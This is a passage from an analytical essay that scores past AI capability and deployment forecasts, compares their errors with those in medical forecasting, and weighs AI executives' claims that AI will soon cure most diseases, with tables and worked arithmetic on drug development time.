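One score depended on which version of the forecast was used. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks a system can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. This time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in the model behind the scenario, but only 66% of the pace in the published graph, which contained an error.

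The group's members moved their forecast dates later during 2025, then began moving them earlier in 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median estimate of when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario, although it was behind when they graded 2025. They now expect systems that can replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027. The lead is uncertain because METR's estimate covers one company, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace.

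Other forecasts for these years were too early. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but didn't say whose code he meant. That was not true of software in general by September, though Amodei said in October that it was true inside Anthropic. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected America's leading companies to keep a lasting lead through secret algorithms. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks this as wrong because Chinese systems were only three to six months behind. It also finds AI revenue well below the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched.

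The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts for the year ahead, made from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Nobody can tell whether a 48% success rate is good, because the forecasts don't include probabilities. That rate would be impressive if the events had seemed 20% likely, but poor if they had seemed 80% likely.

### The newest scores

The AI Digest ran a survey around the end of 2024 in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

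| Measure | Starting level | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after a new model) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 55% (72% after a new model) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
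| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with errors in both directions. The revenue forecast was worse, even though the respondents expected faster progress than almost anyone else. This was partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure, and revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many of the respondents who explained their answers expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold from the newer figure. Tripling that figure would have given $19.2 billion.

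Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The experts predicted 3.4 hours and the superforecasters 3.5, when the record was 1.5. Before the survey closed, METR reported a new model at 3.1 hours, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

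In January 2026, Cotra forecast ten specific AI achievements for the year, and in August she graded her forecasts in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had given a 20% chance that AI would write a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. She judged that AI had met this in spirit, though some readers doubted that it could explain its proofs well enough. Progress in video and practical organisation was roughly on schedule. She was unsure whether an AI agent could plan a child's birthday party for 20 guests, and found no sign that one could organise a wedding. Overall, she estimated that progress was 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, but warned that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

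The result was similar for Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. The top score was 154 at the start of 2026 and had been rising by about 15 points a year, so extending the trend gave roughly 169 for December. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reports a record of 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The trend forecast was therefore too low, but only by about four months of progress at the old rate.

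*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored several groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when an executive says something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months. He had argued in 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the result supports his earlier view, although he also lists his own forecasts as too slow.

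### Capability too late, deployment too early?

Some examples in this record don't fit the common summary that people expect new AI abilities to arrive later than they do and to be put to use sooner than they are.

| | Forecast too early | Forecast too late |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Chess champion by 1967; 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 50% on MATH; Olympiad gold; theorems for top journals |
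| Deployment | Most Lyft rides by 2021; fewer radiologists | AI companies' revenue in 2025 |

The pattern did not hold for capability until the 1970s, and it holds only loosely for the most recent benchmarks. Its strongest support comes from mathematics between 2021 and 2026. Progress there may have been so fast because computers can check many mathematical answers automatically, which makes it easy to train and test systems on them. But computers can also check software repairs, and forecasters in 2025 expected more progress on those than occurred. Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of that miss, since OpenAI said in February 2026 that many of the tests it had examined rejected correct solutions.

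Revenue is the best counterexample on deployment. Anyone with a credit card can subscribe to a chatbot, and a company can buy a coding tool without regulatory approval, whereas a robotaxi needs a vehicle, a permit and local trust. The obstacles to adoption differ so much that a single correction probably won't suit all deployment forecasts. Revenue is an imperfect measure of how widely AI is used, because a few heavy users can account for a lot of it.

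The comparison is also weak because different people made the two kinds of forecast. Most of the capability dates that were too late came from panels with nothing to sell, while most of the deployment dates that were too early came from company founders. Zimmer and Musk had reasons to be optimistic whatever the subject. The pattern disappears among the 421 forecasters of 2025, who answered both kinds of question. They were close on capability, too low on revenue and too high on public concern. The experts' forecast of 7.3% for self-driving trips in 2027 will be a better test, since the same panel has also forecast benchmarks and has no self-driving fleet to promote.

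### Scoring forecasts of human-level AI

Forecasts of AGI get the most attention and are the hardest to score, because people disagree about what would count as AGI. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between capability, deployment and the resulting changes in society. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 69 years earlier than the median date for the full automation of labour. If machines reached the first milestone in 2040, that forecast would prove slightly too late, but the forecast for full automation could remain unresolved for decades.

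The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a fairly strict definition of AGI in spring 2026. The system must be on sale, outperform nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human work. More than half of the panel must also agree that it exists. The experts thought this was 80% likely to happen before 2100, and their median date, assuming it does, was 2050. Without that assumption, the date by which they considered AGI more likely than not would be between 2050 and 2065.

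Lifland and colleagues expect AI systems that can replace human AI researchers in 2027. Much of the gap between their forecast and the panel's comes from disagreement about the speed of progress, but some of it comes from different definitions. A system that a company used only internally could meet Lifland's definition but not the panel's, and so could a system that was excellent at AI research but poor at law.

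Until such a question is settled, researchers can only check whether forecasters are consistent. The forecast date moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which suggests that the earlier date was poorly founded. The later date may not be more accurate, because ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and respondents may have overreacted to it.

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Using Bostrom as the judge avoided the need to define AGI and will make the question easy to score, but the answer will depend partly on what he thinks the term means.

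## Which medical forecasting errors recur in AI

Forecasting "general" AI is difficult in much the same way as forecasting a "cure". But similar errors can have different causes, and many AI forecasts have missed in the opposite direction from most medical ones. A correction from medicine helps in AI forecasting only if the cause of the medical error is also present in AI.

### Failed attempts and slow results

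A medical treatment must pass every stage of testing, and a late failure usually ends the attempt after years of work. AI developers fail often too, but each failure loses them much less time and money. When an AI agent gets a programming task wrong, its developers can change the instructions and run it again within hours, or run hundreds of copies at once. Copying a working version costs little, while a drug maker has to manufacture every dose.

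Suppose each attempt has an 8% chance of success, like an ordinary drug entering phase 1. The chance that at least one of thirty independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.92³⁰, or about 92%. A software team might make thirty attempts in an afternoon, while thirty drug programmes would take many years and a great deal of money.

Retrying helps only if the system can sometimes succeed and there is a way to recognise the successful attempt. A computer can check mathematical proofs, so it can pick out the one correct proof among thirty. A patient who gets thirty different diagnoses, one of them correct, is no better off if nobody can tell which one is right.

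Attrition matters more once a system works. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the stages that follow the invention of a method. Companies must build products with it, people must decide to use them, and organisations must adapt. Any of these stages can take years. But a product that finds no users this year can be relaunched next year, whereas a drug that fails in phase 3 is usually abandoned. These stages therefore mostly delay AI applications, so multiplying their pass rates, as forecasters do in medicine, would underestimate the chance of success.

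Slow feedback is also a smaller problem for AI capability forecasts. Steinhardt learned within ten months that the forecasts for the MATH benchmark were far too low, and his own forecasts the following year were close. DNA sequencing, where forecasters were also too cautious, is a better medical precedent for these forecasts than drug development.

Feedback may become slower as AI improves. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Comparing AI with people on month-long projects requires finding people willing to spend a month on each one. There is hardly any feedback yet on forecasts of human-level AI, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

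### Judging one's own work

Trial leaders were far too confident that their own trials would close on time. The closest equivalent in AI is a company head forecasting the company's own product, as Musk did when he promised a million robotaxis. But the planning fallacy can't explain why contest forecasters underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, because they were predicting other people's work and expected it to take longer than it did.

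People also misjudge how much AI speeds up their own work. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their effect. In May 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report that drew on a staff survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

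### What speakers gain from a date

A company may find it easier to raise money and recruit staff if it says its systems will soon do the work of researchers. But it may prefer to sound cautious in a safety report, because reaching a threshold in its own safety policy can bring new obligations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement shows that a company's incentives don't always favour the earliest date, but it doesn't show that Anthropic slanted its judgement.

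People who warn about AI also have an incentive to predict near dates, because a danger two years away makes a stronger case for donations and new laws than one thirty years away. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) argues that bold claims are the best way to get attention in technology, citing *AI 2027*, which made Daniel Kokotajlo much better known. But a near date is also risky for him, because he will probably have to answer for it, unlike the officials who set distant cancer targets.

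Critics of rapid timelines also have a stake in their position. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that their original essay quickly became the most influential thing either had done. They renamed their newsletter after the essay and began expanding the essay into a book, so they would now have more to lose by changing their minds.

In medicine, it usually makes sense to discount dates predicted by people with something to sell. That rule would have worked badly for recent AI progress, because superforecasters with no product to promote misjudged it more than the heads of AI companies did.

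The older record of AI forecasts also overrepresents a few groups. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people interviewed by one person in 2011 and 2012. A large collection can therefore represent only a few independent opinions. Surveying everyone who publishes at major conferences reduces this problem, although the forecasts from those surveys have recently been too cautious.

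Targets have influenced AI spending much as they influenced cancer research. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States responded with a research consortium of its own. Ten years later, Japan had not built the machines. Cautious writers can also mix what they expect with what they want. Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a description, a prediction and a prescription, so readers have to work out whether they are predicting slow change or recommending it.

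### Definitions, trends and precedents

Sarma and colleagues report that even when researchers agree on a definition of human-level AI, rewording the question can shift the forecast by 10 to 15 years. A doctor can check whether a patient still has a disease, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people may not know whether AGI exists even after someone has built it.

"Recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, has a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation's part in AI research to grow gradually, with no sudden moment when self-improvement begins. Their opponents at the AI Futures Project also expect a continuous process, but a very fast one. If progress is fairly fast in 2030, both sides could say they were right.

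Extending a trend is risky in AI for some of the same reasons as in medicine. The period a forecaster extrapolates from can matter more than any other assumption. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of the tasks AI systems could complete grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. If a system can handle one-hour tasks today, the slower trend gives nine-hour tasks in two years, and the faster trend gives 100-hour tasks. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. METR's figures for Anthropic use a different measure and show no such slowdown by autumn 2026.

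Gains in life expectancy slowed when child deaths had little further to fall. Gains in benchmark scores also slow as the scores approach their maximum, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. The slowdown in life expectancy was real, but benchmark scores may level off near 100% only because the test has become too easy.

Precedents can also stop applying. Many people infer from the excessive promises of early AI researchers that present forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. Early programs often solved simplified problems but failed on larger ones. Danny Hillis, who was a student at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1970s, found that "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that". Similarly, treatments have worked in mice and failed in people.

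By 2021, AI systems were improving fairly regularly as researchers added data and computing power. A forecaster who relied on AI's failures in the 1970s would have been too cautious, like the experts in 2020 who relied on how long earlier vaccines had taken. In both cases, an important cause of the old delays had weakened. The best way to check a precedent is therefore to find out why the earlier projects were slow and whether that reason still applies.

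### When AI speeds up AI research

A better AI system can help build its successor, whereas a new medicine rarely makes the next clinical trial faster. METR studied this effect at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

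At 1.9 times the old pace, progress that used to take four years would take about 2.1. When METR includes models from all developers, the multiple falls to 1.4, and the same progress would take about 2.9 years. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it is very unsure of that figure. If the figure is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 added to the old pace, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. They also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

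Outsiders can't fully check these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

The estimate also mainly covers tasks with clear answers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so doubling researchers' output usually won't double the pace of progress.

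A forecaster can no longer assume that AI will improve at the average rate of the past few years. Medical forecasters seldom had to allow for a technology that sped up its own development.

### High scores and dependable work

An AI model can score high on a test and still fail in ways that matter in use. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, their average success rate fell to 86%.

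Requiring all sixteen answers to be right turned small differences in accuracy into large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 percentage points below GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points below it under this requirement.

GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly 97.8% of the time on a single try and got all sixteen tries at a question right 92.4% of the time. If its errors were independent, the second figure would be only about 70%. It was higher because the model got most questions right on every try and a few wrong on nearly every try. Users can plan around such errors more easily if they know where they occur. Across all the models, about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

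The exam doesn't show that AI is less dependable than people. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and someone that accurate would get sixteen in a row right only about a fifth of the time if their errors were independent. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the models would probably do better on ordinary easy questions.

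A company that wants software to complete sixteen steps without supervision needs all sixteen to be right, so a forecast based on the single-try score will predict this ability too early. The delay may be short, because success on the stricter measure rose from 49.7% with Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% with Fable 5.2.

Answering simple questions reliably may not be enough for professional work. *Lab vs. Life* argues that the tasks easiest to benchmark are the least like what professionals do, so people who judge AI by benchmark scores overestimate its effects.

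### How fast AI will spread

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects of AI to take decades, though they don't assume that AI will stop improving. They compare AI to electricity. For a World Bank conference, Narayanan used the electrification of factories as an example of how organisations must change before they benefit from a new technology.

They also examined about 50 kinds of software that institutions use to make decisions about individuals, such as tools that predict who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One company's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also cite a study that found 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

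In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo, one of their opponents, predicted what 2026 would look like. They call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded.

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without going through their institutions, even though hospitals may need years to approve a sepsis tool. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

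The reply is most convincing about AI companies. In the project's scenario, these companies matter more than hospitals or courts, and few rules prevent them from using their newest systems in their own research. METR's findings at Anthropic support this part of the argument. There is much less evidence that far more capable systems would then overcome other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

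The two sides' figures are compatible, because a doctor who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user but adds almost nothing to the hours of use. Revenue growth supports the AI Futures Project's view. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in part of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits everyday experience better. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, writes that most people's contact with AI products is still marginal.

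Narayanan and Kapoor's position has become more conditional. In their 2025 guide, they said their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In a keynote the following July, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

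*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a change can be slow and still unlike any earlier one. The objection is fair, because how fast AI changes things and how unusual it is are separate questions. Forecasts of speed should be easier to score, but when asked what 2027 would look like, Narayanan and Kapoor said it would be much like 2025. That answer has no criterion for deciding whether it came true, so people will probably disagree about it.

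Medicine has examples of both fast and slow adoption. COVID-19 vaccines met an urgent need and spread within weeks, while the gene therapy Beqvez had no users among haemophilia patients, who already had effective drugs.

### The mechanisms compared

The table gives separate verdicts for forecasts of what AI can do and forecasts of how people will use it.

| Mechanism | Cause in medicine | AI capability | AI deployment |
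|---|---|---|---|
| Attrition | A treatment must pass every stage | Does not carry over | Partly |
| Slow feedback | Patients' outcomes take years | Does not carry over | Partly |
| Planning fallacy | People judge their own projects | Partly | Partly |
| Incentives and choice of speakers | Optimists join the field and get quoted | Partly | Carries over |
| Targets read as forecasts | Institutions name dates to raise money | Carries over | Carries over |
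| Shifting definitions | "Cure" has several meanings | Carries over | Partly |
| Trend extension | The source of past gains runs out | Partly | Partly |
| Outdated reference classes | The cause of earlier delays has gone | Carries over | Partly |

Slow feedback may become a problem for capability forecasts as tests cover longer tasks. Definitions cause less trouble for deployment forecasts because people can count revenue or robotaxi trips, although they may disagree about how to interpret those figures.

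### Lengthening every timeline

Suppose a forecaster reads about cures that arrived later than predicted and decides to lengthen every timeline by half. If a trial leader expects to finish in 24 months, the forecaster predicts 36. That forecast would be correct if the trial took 36 months, an invented but plausible figure.

In August 2021, the forecasters expected AI to solve about half of the MATH problems by June 2025, 46 months later. The rule extends this to 69 months, or May 2027. AI reached that score in 10 months, so the rule increases the error from 36 months to 59.

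A rule based on the MATH result would shorten every timeline to about a fifth. It fails just as badly on the trial, giving a forecast of five months. It would also have made Steinhardt's forecasts the following year less accurate, because they needed hardly any correction.

Halving a forecast probability can improve a medical forecast but worsen an AI one. Halving the trial leaders' average forecast lowers it from 72% to 36%, much closer to the 13% of trials that closed on time. Experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, and halving that to 4.3% worsens their Brier score from 0.84 to 0.92.

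A forecaster could have known some of the relevant differences beforehand. The trial leaders were predicting how their own plans would go, which depended on ethics committees, hospitals and patients, while the MATH forecasters were predicting the best result from many laboratories, any of which could succeed, on a test that computers can mark quickly.

Dividing AI forecasts into capability and deployment is still not enough. Lengthening Zimmer's five-year forecast for Lyft by half would have improved it, though even seven and a half years was too short. The same adjustment would have made forecasts of AI companies' 2025 revenue worse, because they were already too low. Robotaxis need permits, so their timelines resemble those of clinical trials more than those of coding tools.

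## Forecasts that AI will soon cure most diseases

Since 2024 the heads of several AI companies have suggested that AI could end most diseases within about a decade. AI would have to become good enough to find the cures, which would then have to pass clinical trials and reach patients. Forecasters have recently underestimated what AI can do, but for decades they have expected new treatments to arrive sooner than they did.

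### The forecasts and their conditions

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei forecast that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. The 5 to 10 years begin only when someone builds "powerful AI", by which he meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as a great many copies. He thought this could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that it could be only one or two years away, or considerably further.

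By August 2026 he sounded more apologetic, writing that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises". Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes this and adds that he was also asking regulators to prepare for a flood of good new drugs, so he hadn't withdrawn the forecast.

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs. In April 2025 he said the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. He also said AI might cut the time needed to design a drug from years to "maybe months or maybe even weeks". VentureBeat quotes a more cautious remark from the same broadcast, that "one day maybe we can cure all disease". By early 2026 he was saying drug discovery could become "1,000 times more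 efficient", Fortune (2026) reports.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in September 2025 that "maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer". Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. A month later the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, made a forecast much like the one von Eschenbach had made for 2015, saying that two new government supercomputers could help turn most cancers into manageable conditions in "the next five or eight years" (Fortune (2025)).

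| Speaker | Forecast | Condition | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | 50 to 100 years of medical progress in 5 to 10 | Powerful AI | 2031 to 2036 at the earliest |
| Hassabis, 2025 | End of disease within reach | None | About 2035 |
| Altman, 2025 | AI works out how to cure cancer | Perhaps 10 gigawatts | No date |
| Wright, 2025 | Most cancers manageable | New supercomputers | 2030 to 2033 |

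### What would count as success

Amodei's forecast is the easiest to score because he listed results. They include reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all infectious diseases, a doubling of the human lifespan, and the elimination of most cancer. He thought reductions of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths seemed possible. A 95% cut would lower the American cancer death rate from 139.4 per 100,000, its 2024 level, to about 7. To get there in ten years, the rate would have to fall by about 26% a year, compared with 1.7% in 2024.

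Counting deaths is a strict test, because a cure approved in the tenth year would hardly have affected them yet. A more lenient test might require that, for most of the ten diseases that kill the most people, regulators have approved treatments that prevented at least 90% of deaths in trials. Neither test fits the lifespan prediction, and Amodei concedes in a footnote that people might double the human lifespan within the period without being able to tell.

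The condition that powerful AI must arrive first is a bigger problem. Amodei gave proving unsolved theorems as an example of what powerful AI could do, and AI systems proved several famous theorems in 2026, so someone could argue that the forecast period has begun. But if most diseases are still around in 2036, a defender could reply that the AI of 2026 wasn't powerful enough. De Grey's forecast about mice had a similar problem, because it could never fail without its funding. Naming a judge now to decide when powerful AI has arrived would prevent that argument.

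Altman's statement would be hard to score even if it had a date, because an AI system could "figure out" a cure and nobody would know that it worked until patients had tried it. Hassabis's two statements need separate scores, because the time needed to design a drug could shrink to weeks while most diseases remained uncured.

### Amodei's argument

Amodei rejects both the view that superintelligent machines would transform the world in days and the view that physical and social obstacles would make extra intelligence nearly useless. Just as economists ask how much more a factory would produce with one more worker, he asks how much faster a field would progress with more intelligence, and what would then limit it.

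He himself lists many obstacles in biology. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies in people take years or decades. Good data are scarce because it is hard to isolate one effect from thousands of others. Living things are so complex that interventions have unpredictable results. The laws of physics limit what any intelligence can do, and trials are subject to regulation, some of which he considers unnecessary.

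He then argues that progress in biology depends heavily on a small number of discoveries, mostly tools such as CRISPR that let scientists measure or change living things precisely. He estimates that about one is made each year and that together they drive more than half of all progress. Powerful AI would act as a "virtual biologist" that plans experiments and directs people or robots to run them. If it raised the rate of such discoveries tenfold, those that would now take 50 to 100 years would take five to ten. He thinks a hundredfold increase is unlikely, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments have to be repeated.

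Amodei argues that more intelligence would produce more discoveries because the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and because many could have been made earlier. For example, scientists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

That example is weaker than it looks, partly because discoveries tend to seem obvious in hindsight. Biologists saw the odd repeated sequences in the 1980s but only worked out in the 2000s that they belonged to an immune system, after comparing them with databases of viral DNA that hadn't existed before. Some of the 25 years were therefore spent waiting for data.

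Amodei's arithmetic also has a gap. If the big discoveries account for half of progress and only that half becomes ten times faster, overall progress is 5.5 times faster (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1). Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, near the bottom of his range, and five years would bring 27.5. Amodei answers that everything else in medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries. It does follow, but slowly, as with the first CRISPR treatment, which regulators approved 11 years after scientists described the tool.

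He expects that delay to shrink as well. He says trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes many patients. A standard formula supports this, since doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients a trial needs to about a quarter. The leukaemia drug imatinib went from its first human trial to approval in less than three years. He thinks each drug could take about a year, with many in development at once, and cites the COVID-19 vaccines as a precedent. Those vaccines are an unusually favourable example, because they had a head start and the virus spread fast.

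### How much time a partial speed-up saves

Suppose it takes *T* years to develop a treatment, and AI makes a share *s* of that work *k* times faster while the rest takes as long as before. The new time is:

New time = *T* × (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

If the whole path takes 12 years and AI makes 40% of it ten times faster, the new time is 12 × (0.6 + 0.04), or about 7.7 years, which is only about 1.6 times faster overall.

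| Share of the path that AI speeds up | Total if that share is ten times faster | Total if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.8 years | 9.6 years |
| 40% | 7.7 years | 7.2 years |
| 60% | 5.5 years | 4.8 years |
| 80% | 3.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 100% | 1.2 years | 0 years |

The share of development time spent on discovery matters much more than how many times faster discovery becomes. If discovery takes 40% of a 12-year path, making it 1,000 times faster instead of ten times faster saves less than six more months. The 40% figure may also be too high. It leaves 7.2 years for trials and review, while IQVIA's median for clinical development is ten years. If ten years of trials follow 4.8 years of discovery, making discovery ten times faster reduces the total from 14.8 years to about 10.5.

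This calculation covers one successful drug, but most drugs fail, and developers often have to start again. Suppose that companies test five candidates for a disease at a time, each with the ordinary 8% chance of approval, and begin another five only if all of them fail. If failures are independent, a round succeeds 34% of the time, so getting a treatment takes almost three rounds on average. The next table adds one improvement per row.

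| Improvement | Length of a round | Chance that a round succeeds | Average wait for a treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | 34% | 35 years |
| Discovery, 40% of the path, is ten times faster | 7.7 years | 34% | 23 years |
| Candidates are also twice as likely to win approval | 7.7 years | 58% | 13 years |
| Trials and review also take half as long | 4.1 years | 58% | 7 years |

Faster discovery alone cuts the wait by about a third, while all three improvements together cut it by four-fifths. Doubling the approval rate is plausible, since it would only require raising the phase 2 pass rate from 29% to 58%. The real waits would differ, because many drugs fail early, which shortens a round, and candidates for the same disease tend to fail together, which makes more rounds necessary. But the calculation gives a fivefold gain without an extraordinary improvement in any single step,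 as long as AI also improves the success rate and somebody shortens the trials. Amodei's forecast depends on those two conditions, and most of the objections to it are about them.

### Objections about data

Emilia Javorsky argues in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026) that technology executives promise more than the evidence supports. Javorsky is a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. The institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* describes her view that the complexity of biology, poor data and misdirected incentives hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence does. She does see good uses for AI in finding drugs, running trials and cutting needless bureaucracy.

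Her employer has campaigned against building superintelligence, so it benefits if cures don't require it, while Anthropic and OpenAI have the opposite interest. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, agrees with much but not all of the essay. In *F Cancer*, he most welcomes its objection to the idea that technology alone can solve such problems.

The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe wrote, in a passage that Transformer quotes, that drug researchers have "piles and piles" of data but don't know how to clean and categorize it, or even whether anyone can. AlphaFold succeeded partly because biologists had spent decades filling a public database with protein structures in a standard format. No such database exists for cancer, which is more than 200 diseases. Scientists also have trouble watching a tumour change, because measuring what is inside a cell usually kills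 it.

In *Folds*, Lorentzen and Jensen predict that AI will not revolutionize drug design, because not knowing a protein's structure is rarely the main obstacle to making a good drug. They compare current hopes to those for the Human Genome Project, which changed research far more than treatment. They do expect predicted protein structures to transform biomedical science within five years. The comparison is apt, but their forecast is no easier to score than the ones they criticize, because "revolutionise" has no agreed meaning.

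Amodei responds to all these objections by arguing that the critics are thinking of AI as a tool for analysing existing data, while he means a scientist that would produce new data. Some of this is starting to happen. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a common specification that lets AI agents operate microscopes, robotic arms and other laboratory equipment, and cuts the time needed to connect devices from weeks to hours or minutes. Biotechnology companies are also running large numbers of experiments to create training data.

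However, robots can't yet do most of the work. James Zou, a Stanford scientist who builds automated research systems, says robots are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that animal work is much harder. Jacob Kimmel, whose company works on ageing, told Transformer that nobody will be able to scale up measurements of how long a primate lives. So the objection about data is strong for slow diseases and ageing, but weaker for questions that researchers can answer using cells in a dish.

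### Objections about trials

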